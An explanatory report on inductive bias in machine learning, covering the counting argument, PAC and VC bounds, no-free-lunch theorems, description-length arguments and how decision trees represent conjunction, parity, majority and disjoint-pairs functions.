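# Inductive bias: how the language a learning algorithm uses decides which functions are cheap to learn

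## What inductive bias is and why learning needs it

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the examples equally well. The term comes from machine learning, where a program receives a limited number of labelled examples and has to produce a rule that also labels new cases. The examples alone never determine the rule, and the choice depends largely on the language in which the algorithm writes its rules, such as decision trees, if-then rules, weighted sums or tables of probabilities. A rule that takes one line in one of these languages can take exponentially many in another, and rules with longer descriptions generally take more examples to learn.

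### Learning from a table of examples

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the problem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three attributes, and each attribute is Boolean, meaning that its value is 0 or 1: the bowl is hot or not (x1), bright in colour or not (x2), reeking or not (x3). The label is also Boolean: tasty or not. Three attributes allow 2^3 = 8 different bowls. Suppose that someone has tried five of them, with these results:

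| x1 (hot) | x2 (bright) | x3 (reeking) | Tasty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |

The target function is the true rule that assigns a label to every bowl. A hypothesis is the learner's guess at that rule. The representation language is the set of expressions the learner can use to write hypotheses, such as all decision trees.

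Choosing that language can rule out almost every function before the program is given any examples. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* illustrates this with a program that learns on which days a friend enjoys a water sport. Six weather attributes give 96 possible days, so there are 2^96 possible target functions, about 8 × 10^28. The program can only express hypotheses that fix the values of some attributes and ignore the rest, and there are 973 of those. If none of them matches the friend's taste, the program can't learn the target function from any number of examples.

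### Mitchell's definition and the counting argument

Mitchell introduced the term in a 1980 technical report at Rutgers University, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By bias he meant "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from whether each one fits the examples exactly. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, widen his definition to any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects. This report uses Mitchell's narrower sense.

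Inductive bias is different from two other things called bias. One is unfairness, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) classes as unequal treatment of people from different groups. The other is the bias in the bias-variance decomposition, which *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* (Dietterich and Kong) defines as the systematic error that remains after averaging an algorithm's hypotheses over many training sets of the same size.

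Mitchell claimed that a learner without any bias cannot generalize, and counting the possible functions shows why. A Boolean function of n attributes assigns a label to each of the 2^n possible cases. Each label can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. That is 256 for n = 3, about 4.3 billion for n = 5, and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

Each new case the learner sees fixes one entry of the column. After m distinct cases, 2^(2^n − m) functions still fit. For any unseen case, we can pair each of these functions with the one that differs from it only on that case. Both functions in a pair fit the examples, but one gives 0 on the unseen case and the other gives 1. So exactly half of the remaining functions give 1 on that case, whatever the examples were.

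With five bowls tried, 2^(8 − 5) = 8 functions survive. They agree on the five known bowls and differ on the other three:

| Untried bowl (x1 x2 x3) | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | f7 | f8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row has four 0s and four 1s. Tasting a sixth bowl would leave four functions, split two against two on each of the remaining two bowls. A learner that treats all consistent functions alike therefore has no basis for predicting an untried bowl, however many others it has tasted. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) write in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that without bias, a learner classifies unobserved cases no better than random guessing.

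A learner that starts with no bias cannot pick up a good one from experience. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with the same counting argument. Each past problem can be treated as a single example whose label is the entire function that solved it. Predicting the function for the next problem is then itself a learning problem, and the past examples support every possible function equally. The paper adds a toy model of evolution, in which creatures with fixed input-output functions survive a day only if they respond correctly to that day's input. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if the population (or program) favors some functions over others from the start.

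A serious objection to the count is that it gives all 256 functions the same weight. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that, under the same equal weighting, every learning algorithm has an average error of exactly one half on unseen cases across all possible target functions. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Rao and colleagues replied in 1995 that a uniform average describes a random universe in which learning is impossible, so all algorithms should be expected to do equally badly there. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with the critics, arguing that Wolpert never justified the uniform weighting.

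Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker claim, which needs no weighting: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The oatmeal table shows this. Whatever a learner predicts for the three untried bowls, one of the eight surviving functions contradicts it on all three, and some other learner would have output that function. This is enough to support Mitchell's conclusion, and it seems right to take no more than this from the argument. Some biases may still suit the problems people actually meet much better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also suggest that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of allowed hypotheses, and that we should judge an algorithm by how well it does relative to the set it receives, separately from whether that set suits the problem.

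### Restriction bias and preference bias

A restriction bias excludes some functions from the language altogether. Suppose the oatmeal learner may write only conjunctions, that is, hypotheses that require some attributes to be 1, require others to be 0 and ignore the rest. Three options for each of three attributes give 27 conjunctions, and the function that is always 0 makes 28, out of 256 functions in all. Only two of the 28 fit the five known bowls:

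- hot AND bright (f2 in the table)
- hot AND bright AND NOT reeking (f1)

Both give 0 for bowls 001 and 101, so the learner can predict two bowls that nobody has tried. It still can't predict 111, because the two conjunctions disagree there. The restriction can also leave the learner with no hypothesis. If bowl 001 turned out to be tasty, no conjunction would fit, because the tasty bowls 110 and 001 have no attribute value in common. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, warns that this happens easily and that a single mislabelled example can be enough to eliminate every hypothesis.

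A preference bias ranks the functions without excluding any. A decision tree tests one attribute at a time and ends each path with a label. Trees can express all 256 functions, but the usual learning algorithms look for small trees first. No tree with a single test fits the five bowls, and exactly one function that fits them can be expressed with two tests. The tree tests whether the bowl is hot and, if so, whether it is bright. This function is f2, so the learner predicts that bowl 111 is tasty. If that prediction is wrong, the learner can move on to a larger tree.

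A different preference reverses the prediction. Mitchell's chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, describes an algorithm called FIND-S, which outputs the most specific conjunction that fits the positive examples. Here that is f1, which classifies bowl 111 as not tasty. Neither preference is unreasonable, and the five examples give no reason to choose one over the other. The chapter raises the question of why one should prefer the most specific hypothesis to the most general one, or to something in between.

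Dietterich and Kong call the two kinds of bias absolute and relative. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call them restriction and preference, terms they credit to Mitchell's 1997 textbook. In Dietterich and Kong's scheme, an absolute bias is inappropriate when the language contains no good approximation to the target function. A relative bias can be too strong, so that the learner passes over a good hypothesis for a worse one it ranks higher, or too weak, so that too many candidates remain.

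Researchers still disagree about how much to restrict the functions a learner can choose from. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that restriction is unnecessary and usually undesirable. To fit a curve to points, for example, one can allow only low-order polynomials, or allow high orders and penalize the higher-order coefficients more heavily. In his experiments, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every training-set size. Classical theory proves that a sufficiently small class of hypotheses keeps training error close to error on new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues find no comparable theorem for a preference among individual hypotheses in a very large class, and they argue that calling the preferred ones "simple", as often happens in arguments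 for Wilson's view, does not supply one.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if simple means short, then simplicity depends on the description language, and a suitable code can make any preference look like a preference for short descriptions. The choice of language therefore still matters when there is no restriction on which functions a learner can express. A learner that prefers small trees and one that prefers few rules may both be able to express every function, yet favour quite different ones.

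The attributes used to describe examples are also part of the language. Gordon and desJardins imagine a learner that sees two blocks on a table, a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that describes blocks by size and colour will expect a small blue sphere to stay put, while one that uses shape will expect it to roll. Some learners change their language during learning by building new attributes.

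### Terms, clauses and normal forms

All the languages use a few common logical forms, defined here as in Rivest (1987), *Learning Decision Lists*. An AND is true when all its parts are true, and an OR is true when at least one part is. A literal is an attribute or its negation, such as x3 or NOT x3. A term is an AND of literals. For example, the term x1 AND NOT x3 AND x4 is true when x1 and x4 are 1 and x3 is 0. A clause is an OR of literals. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses. The notation x1x2 is short for "x1 AND x2".

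Every Boolean function has a formula of both kinds, but the lengths can differ a great deal. The DNF formula x1x2 OR x3x4 has two terms. The same function in CNF needs four clauses:

(x1 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x4) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x4)

Each CNF clause contains one attribute from each pair. With a third pair, x5x6, the DNF has three terms and the CNF has eight clauses. Every further pair adds one term to the DNF and doubles the number of clauses in the CNF.

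### The four test functions

We will express the same four functions using decision trees, DNF rules, linear threshold units (weighted sums with a cut-off) and naive Bayes (a method that multiplies probabilities), to compare how easily each method represents them.

- Conjunction is an AND of some of the attributes. The example in the table below is x1x3, which ignores x2 and x4.
- Disjoint pairs is x1x2 OR x3x4 OR ..., with each attribute in exactly one pair.
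- Majority is 1 when at least half of the attributes are 1. It belongs to the m-of-n functions, which are 1 when at least m of n given attributes are 1.
- Parity is 1 when an odd number of attributes are 1.

For four attributes, some of the 16 cases look like this:

| x1 x2 x3 x4 | Conjunction x1x3 | Disjoint pairs | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
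| 1100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cases labelled 1, out of 16 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 8 |

The four functions differ in how much a single attribute reveals about the label. In the conjunction, x1 = 0 is enough to determine the label. In disjoint pairs, x1 affects the label only when its partner x2 is 1 and the other pair is not complete. In majority, seven of the eight cases with x1 = 1 have the label 1, compared with four of the eight with x1 = 0, and the same holds for every other attribute. In parity, four of the eight cases have the label 1 whether x1 is 1 or 0, so x1 alone carries no information about the label. Even three of the four attributes together carry none, because changing the fourth always changes the label.

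## How the length of a description sets the number of examples needed

The more hypotheses a language can express, the more examples a learner needs to tell the good ones from the bad. This relation can be calculated, given a precise definition of successful learning. The usual definition, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, comes from a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

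### PAC learning

Servedio (2025) defines the model in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Cases are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. The target function belongs to a class that the learner does know, such as all conjunctions. After m labelled examples, the learner outputs a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it disagrees with the target function on a new case from the same distribution.

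For every distribution and every target function in the class, a PAC learner must have probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis with error at most ε. It is allowed some error, ε, because some cases may be too rare to appear in the training sample, and some chance of failure, δ, because a random sample can be unrepresentative. With ε = δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training samples lead to a hypothesis that is right on at least 95% of new cases.

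A proper learner outputs hypotheses in the language that defines the target class. An improper learner may use a different language, for example by approximating a conjunction with a weighted sum. Valiant's framework also covers computing time, but the calculations below concern only the number of examples.

### The bound for a finite language

Let |H| be the number of hypotheses in a language H. Suppose that the target function is one of them, and that the learner outputs any hypothesis in H that fits all m examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. The learner fails only if some bad hypothesis fits the whole sample, and the probability of that is easy to limit:

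1. A given bad hypothesis has the right label for a random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits is at most |H| e^(−εm).
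3. This is no more than δ when

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, every hypothesis that fits them has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, so the learner can pick any of these hypotheses. Kearns and Vazirani give this proof in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. The name comes from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, whose *Occam's razor* (1987) showed that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is also a fast learning algorithm in Valiant's sense.

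For 20 attributes and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (ln|H| + 3.0). The table gives this bound for seven languages. The first four fix the form of the target function but not which attributes it depends on.

| Language, n = 20 | Number of hypotheses | Natural logarithm | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of some attributes | 2^20, about 1.0 × 10^6 | 13.9 | 338 |
| Majority of some attributes | 2^20, about 1.0 × 10^6 | 13.9 | 338 |
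| Conjunctions | 3^20, about 3.5 × 10^9 | 22.0 | 500 |
| Disjoint pairs | about 2.4 × 10^10 | 23.9 | 538 |
| Decision trees with 16 leaves | at most 2.1 × 10^31 | 72.1 | 1,503 |
| Linear threshold units | fewer than 2^340 | 235.7 | 4,774 |
| All Boolean functions | 2^1,048,576 | 726,817 | 14.5 million |

A parity or majority function either includes or leaves out each of the 20 attributes, so there are 2^20 of each kind. In a conjunction, each attribute must be 1, must be 0, or does not matter, which gives 3^20 possibilities. The figure for disjoint pairs is the number of ways to pair up some or all of the 20 attributes. A tree with 16 leaves contains 15 tests, which allows 9,694,845 shapes, 20^15 choices of attributes and 2^16 ways to label the leaves. This counts some functions more than once, which only makes the bound more conservative. For threshold units, each of the 2^20 cases divides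 the possible settings of the 20 weights and the threshold into those that give 1 and those that give 0. These divisions create fewer than 2^340 regions, and all settings within a region express the same function.

The last row shows Mitchell's point about unbiased learners in another form. A learner that allows every function would need 14.5 million examples by this bound, but only 1,048,576 different cases exist.

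The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer are often enough. If all cases are equally likely, a program that only memorizes labels will have seen 95% of the cases after about 3.1 million draws. The difference is more striking for parity functions. Under the same equal weighting, 25 random examples are enough to identify the right one exactly, with 95% probability. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all cases, so each example eliminates a given wrong one with probability one half. By the union bound, the probability that any wrong parity remains after m examples is at most 2^20 × 2^(−m), which falls below 0.05 at m = 25.

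Parity is therefore a small class, and it is among the functions that need the fewest examples when the learner's language consists of parities. Many people consider it hard because no single attribute carries any information about the label. When parity is hard to learn with a tree or a weighted sum, the cause is the language. The same is true of the other three test functions, which all need between 338 and 538 examples by this bound when the language is made for them.

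### Charging each hypothesis for its own length

The finite bound treats all hypotheses in the language alike. A refinement lets the number of examples depend on the hypothesis that the learner actually finds. Give each hypothesis h a binary code of L(h) bits, such that no code is the beginning of another. For any such code, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all hypotheses is at most 1. The proof then divides the permitted failure probability δ unequally and allots δ × 2^(−L(h)) to h. The shares add up to at most δ, and the same argument as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples satisfies

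error of h ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

At ε = 0.05, each extra bit of description adds about 14 examples to the number needed. The language can contain infinitely many hypotheses, because longer ones get weaker guarantees.

This makes it possible to put a price on a badly suited language. Take the disjoint-pairs function on all 20 attributes, x1x2 OR x3x4 OR ... OR x19x20. Write formulas with an alphabet of 42 symbols: 40 literals, a mark for the end of a term or clause, and a mark for the end of the formula. Six bits per symbol are enough. In DNF the function has ten terms and takes 31 symbols, or 186 bits. In CNF it has 1,024 clauses of ten literals each and takes 11,265 symbols, or 67,590 bits. The bound gives about 2,600 examples for the DNF learner and about 937,000 for the CNF learner, out of 1,048,576 possible cases. The target function and the attributes are the same for both. (A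 CNF learner might in practice do better than its guarantee, since the bound is only an upper limit.)

A short description can also make up for a large number of irrelevant attributes. With 1,000 attributes there are 3^1000 conjunctions, and the finite bound gives about 22,000 examples. If a conjunction's code instead uses 10 bits for the number of literals and 11 bits for each literal, a conjunction of three literals takes 43 bits and about 660 examples suffice. Kearns and Vazirani describe an algorithm that achieves most of this reduction. It first finds the longest conjunction that fits the positive examples, then keeps only enough of its literals to exclude the negative examples, each time choosing the literal that excludes the most of those remaining. The result may be longer than the shortest conjunction by a factor of about the logarithm of m, but finding the shortest one is computationally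 hard.

A program that stores all its examples in a table fits the data, but it does not count as a short description because it uses n + 1 bits per example. For n = 20, the bound on its error is then above 14, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Kearns and Vazirani require the length of the hypothesis to grow more slowly than the number of examples m, in proportion to m^β for some β below 1. As β approaches 1, the number of examples needed in their theorem goes to infinity.

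Real data often contain errors, so no hypothesis in the language fits perfectly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a version of the bound for this situation. The error on new cases exceeds the error on the training examples by at most the square root of (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m). Because of the square root, the learner of conjunctions over 20 attributes needs about 5,000 examples to keep that gap within 0.05, whereas 500 were enough when a hypothesis fit perfectly.

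### VC dimension and the strength of a bias

Counting hypotheses fails when a language can express infinitely many, as with threshold units on real-valued attributes. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible such a language is. A language shatters a set of cases if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the language shatters.

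*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) gives a simple example in which size is the only attribute and every hypothesis is an interval that labels an example 1 if its size lies between two limits. Intervals can label any two sizes in all four ways. With three sizes, no interval contains the smallest and the largest but leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals.

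A linear threshold unit on n attributes has a VC dimension of n + 1. It can shatter the set containing the all-0 case and the n cases with a single 1. The threshold alone determines the label of the all-0 case, and each other case has its own weight, which can put its sum on either side of the threshold. The unit can't shatter any set of n + 2 cases, because any n + 2 points in n-dimensional space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary can separate those groups.

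If a language has VC dimension d, then (4/ε)(d log2(12/ε) + log2(2/δ)) examples are enough for any learner that fits its data. For threshold units with n = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 13,700 examples. That is nearly three times the figure in the table, but the bound also covers real-valued attributes. For some distributions, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. If d is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution.

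The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension. For any number of suitably placed points, choosing a large enough α can make the curve pass above or below the axis at those points in any pattern.

Haussler used VC dimension to measure inductive bias, first in a conference paper and then in a longer 1988 article. He measured the dimension of the "effective hypothesis space", which contains only the hypotheses that an algorithm might output for targets of a given complexity and a given number of examples. A lower dimension means a stronger bias. This definition covers preferences among hypotheses as well as restrictions on them, so two algorithms that use the same language can differ in bias. An algorithm that outputs the most specific conjunction may output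 any conjunction, and Haussler's bound on the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of attributes. An algorithm that prefers conjunctions with few terms has a smaller effective space when the target is short, and its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes.

### Almost every function is long in every language

No language can give most functions short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) binary strings of k bits or less, so fewer than 2^(k+1) functions can have descriptions that short, whatever the strings mean. A function that assigns a binary label to each setting of 20 binary attributes can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Fewer than one in 500 of them has a description at least ten bits shorter than its table, and fewer than one in 2^524,000 has a description at most half as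 long.

A new language changes which functions are short but can't much change how many are, so shortening some descriptions means lengthening others. The bounds above therefore do not favor functions that look simple. Someone could draw 1,000 functions at random from all functions of 20 attributes, fix the list before seeing any data, and use it as a language. Almost every function on the list would take about a million bits to write in an ordinary notation, but if the target function is on the list, 199 examples are enough.

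Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about the classical theory in general, which gives a small class of individually complicated functions the same guarantees as a small class of simple ones. The theorems do not guarantee that the class contains the target function, and the list of 1,000 random functions would almost certainly not contain it.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer are the best-known argument that some biases are better than others only for particular problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorems with a small prediction problem. On each of three mornings, a learner guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier days. There are 8 possible three-day histories and 128 possible learners, one for each way of assigning a guess to the seven possible pasts. Each learner makes no mistakes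 in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

Averaged over the eight histories, all learners therefore do equally well. Wolpert applied this result to cross-validation, a standard method for choosing between learning algorithms by testing them on examples held back from training. By his theorem, cross-validation has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the algorithm that did worst.

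The theorem doesn't contradict the PAC bounds. The bound of 500 examples for conjunctions holds for every distribution over cases, but only if the target function is a conjunction. Only 3.5 billion of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 attributes are conjunctions, so success on all of them barely affects the average. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg calls this kind of guarantee a model-relative justification, where "model" means the class of hypotheses.

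Wolpert also replied to critics of his equal weighting that another weighting could just as well favor one algorithm as its rival, and that averaging over all possible weightings gives the original result again. But that second average also assumes equal weights, this time for the weightings themselves.

Other versions do not rely on an average. In one, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote from a standard textbook, every learner that sees at most half of the possible cases has an expected error of at least one quarter on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument of this kind in 1963, which Sterkenburg (2026) summarizes in *Solomonoff induction*. For any program that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence that it never learns to predict correctly. At each step, we run the program and write down a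 bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. This sequence is itself the output of a program, so another predictor gets every bit right.

If any bias suits nearly all the problems people care about, a bias toward short descriptions is a natural candidate. The main difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language.

### Short in which language?

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

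The same thing happens with Boolean attributes. Replace x1, x2, x3, x4 with new attributes y1 to y4, where each y is the parity of all the x's up to that point. So y1 is x1, y2 is 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and so on. The new attributes carry the same information as the old ones. The parity of all four x's is now the single attribute y4. The old attribute x4, on the other hand, has become the parity of y3 and y4, and takes two terms in DNF:

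(y3 AND NOT y4) OR (NOT y3 AND y4)

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which a learner must guess a function on the numbers 0 to 18 after seeing that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits equally well but maps 0 to 9. Class size doesn't justify preferring the first guess. That guess is one of the 361 linear functions a1x + a0, but the second function belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a1x + a0, which also has 361 members, so the counting bound is the same for both. The second class may seem designed to match the data, but only to someone who already thinks of linear functions as the natural ones.

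The standard reply uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, such as a table of labels. This length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If languages A and B are both universal, meaning that they can express any computation, one can write an interpreter for B in A. Putting this interpreter in front of a program in B turns it into a program in A, and the same works in the other direction. A string's complexities in A and B therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, which is the same for all strings. So two people who begin with "green" and "grue" can disagree about how complex anything is by at most a fixed number of bits.

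Sterkenburg points out that for two languages fixed in advance, the difference in description length per symbol approaches zero as strings get longer, but if the string is fixed first, the difference between two languages chosen afterwards can be arbitrarily large. A learner is usually in the second position, because it has one finite problem and must choose a language for it. By the code-length bound, a ten-kilobyte interpreter (80,000 bits) adds 1.1 million examples at ε = 0.05, which is more than the number of possible cases for a function of 20 attributes. The invariance theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale, and it doesn't apply to languages that machine learning uses, such as DNF or threshold units, because they aren't universal.

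### The argument that real data are compressible

Goldblum and colleagues defend a general bias toward short descriptions on empirical grounds. The counting argument shows that random labels are almost never compressible. They also prove that when labels are uniformly random, any classifier is very unlikely to do appreciably better than guessing on a large dataset, unless its description is comparable in length to the data. So if real labels turn out to be compressible, the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem describes real problems poorly.

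To test this, they used trained neural networks as compressors. When a network assigns probabilities to labels, an encoder can use few bits for likely labels and many for unlikely ones. The total length is the sum of the encoded labels, the compressed network and the program needed to decode them. This total was well below the length of the plain list of labels for most of the data tables they tried and for two standard image collections. Networks designed for images also did well on tables with no spatial structure, which they attribute to a preference for simple functions.

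Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem, and that people do not need to choose a special method for each. They also argue that choosing among methods costs little data. Suppose that someone compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best. By their formula, the error of the chosen model on new cases exceeds its measured error by less than 2.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. (The paper itself gives a looser figure of 3.4.)

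The compression results are good evidence against equal weighting but weaker evidence for one general standard of simplicity, because they measure length in a code built around neural networks. Labels with a short description in that code may have a very long one in DNF. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues raised the related objection that the code-length bound gives a useful guarantee only when the hypotheses that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, so using it to explain good predictions requires an assumption about the data. They consider several possible grounds for that assumption. One is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. Another, which they also do not endorse, is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns for a program to find.

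Ebtekar and colleagues responded to the problem in September 2026 by making the dependence on language part of the theory. They measure the length of a description relative to everything the learner already has access to. A description of *Hamlet* is very long if the text is written out in full, shorter as a compressed file, and only a few words long for someone who has memorized the play. Their ideal learner weights all programs by this relative length. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its program contains information about the data that the learner lacked. In the earlier example, linear functions come first because nobody can specify the rival class briefly without having seen the three data points.

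This is a better answer to Goodman than the invariance theorem, because it gives a reason to prefer one language over another. It helps less in choosing a practical method, because its ideal learner is not computable and it ignores computing time. Sterkenburg had argued in March 2026 that, under the older theory on which this one builds, any working algorithm counts as an approximation of such an ideal if one chooses the universal machine to suit it. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore doesn't favor any algorithm over another.

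The code-length bound suggests that a learner unsure which language to use needs few extra examples if there are few candidates. It could allow hypotheses in four languages and use two extra bits to name the language of each one. At ε = 0.05 the two bits add 28 examples to the bound, and the learner can then use whichever language describes the target function most briefly. It would still have to search all four languages for a hypothesis that fits, and it gains nothing if the target function has a long description in every one.

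## Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an example by applying the test at its root, then following the branch for the attribute's value to the next test, until it reaches a leaf with a label. With Boolean attributes, every test has two branches, so a tree with t tests has t + 1 leaves.

Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is computationally hard, so most programs use a greedy method. They choose the test that looks best at the root, split the examples, do the same within each group, and never revise a choice. The best-known programs of this kind are Ross Quinlan's ID3 and C4.5, from 1986 and 1993, and CART, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. Greedy growth is about as fast as sorting the data, according to van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*

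### Growing a tree one split at a time

Esmeir and Markovitch (2004), in *Lookahead-based Algorithms for Anytime Induction of Decision Trees*, give the basic procedure:

1. If all the examples in a group have the same label, make a leaf with that label.
2. Otherwise, choose the attribute with the highest information gain and split the group by its value.
3. Repeat for each of the new groups.

Information gain measures how much a split reduces the mixture of labels. The mixture in a group of examples E is its entropy. If p is the share of examples with the label 1, then

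entropy(E) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This is 0 bits when all labels are the same and 1 bit when half are 1 and half are 0. If attribute a divides E into E0 and E1, the gain is the entropy before the split minus the weighted average entropy after it:

gain(E, a) = entropy(E) − (|E0|/|E|) entropy(E0) − (|E1|/|E|) entropy(E1)

Take the five bowls of oatmeal that someone has already tried. One of them is tasty, so p = 1/5 and the entropy is 0.722 bits. There are three possible first splits:

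| Split on | Tasty when the value is 0 | Tasty when the value is 1 | Average entropy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot (x1) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.400 | 0.322 |
| Bright (x2) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.551 | 0.171 |
| Reeking (x3) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0.649 | 0.073 |

The program splits on "hot". The three cold bowls all have the label 0, so they form a leaf. The two hot bowls differ only in brightness, so a split on "bright" has a gain of 1 bit and finishes the tree. The tree computes the function f2, hot AND bright.

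Choosing the split that leaves the fewest mistakes wouldn't distinguish the three attributes here. Labelling every bowl 0 makes one mistake, and after any single split the best labels for the two groups still make one mistake. Entropy, however, responds to any change in the proportions. So does the Gini criterion used by CART, which is 4p(1 − p) when scaled to a maximum of 1.

If the examples contain errors, a tree that fits all of them also fits the errors. A program can stop splitting early, for example at a fixed depth, and give each leaf the majority label of its examples. It can also grow the full tree and then prune it. C4.5 estimates an upper limit on the error rate of each branch, and removes the branch if doing so does not raise the estimate. On a set of breast cancer records, Esmeir and Markovitch found that ID3, which doesn't prune, grew trees with 130 leaves on average and classified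 67.1% of new cases correctly. C4.5 with the same splitting criterion produced trees with 11.5 leaves on average and reached 72.7%.

### How many leaves the four test functions need

A path to a leaf fixes the values of the attributes it tests, and every case with those values gets the same label, whatever its other attributes are. This is enough to work out the smallest tree for each of the four test functions.

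A conjunction of k attributes needs only a small decision tree, with k tests and k + 1 leaves. The tree tests the attributes in turn and ends in a 0 leaf as soon as one of them is 0.

Parity requires the largest possible decision tree. Changing any one attribute changes the label, so every path must test all n attributes. The tree therefore has 2^n leaves, one for each combination of attribute values, and takes no less space to write down than the full table of labels.

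The majority function labels a case 1 when at least half of its attributes are 1. If exactly half are 1, changing any of these 1s to a 0 changes the label, so the case's path through the tree must test all of them. No two such cases can therefore share a leaf. With 20 attributes there are 184,756 such cases, so the tree needs at least that many leaves with the label 1.

The same limit follows from the DNF formula for majority. Each path to a positive leaf is a term, and the OR of these terms is a DNF formula for the function. A tree therefore has at least as many positive leaves as the shortest DNF has terms. Similarly, each path to a negative leaf gives a clause that rules out one combination of values, so a tree has at least as many negative leaves as the shortest CNF has clauses. A function can have a small tree only if it has both a short DNF and a short CNF.

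The disjoint-pairs function is short only in DNF. With ten pairs, its CNF has 1,024 clauses, so any decision tree for it needs at least 1,024 negative leaves.

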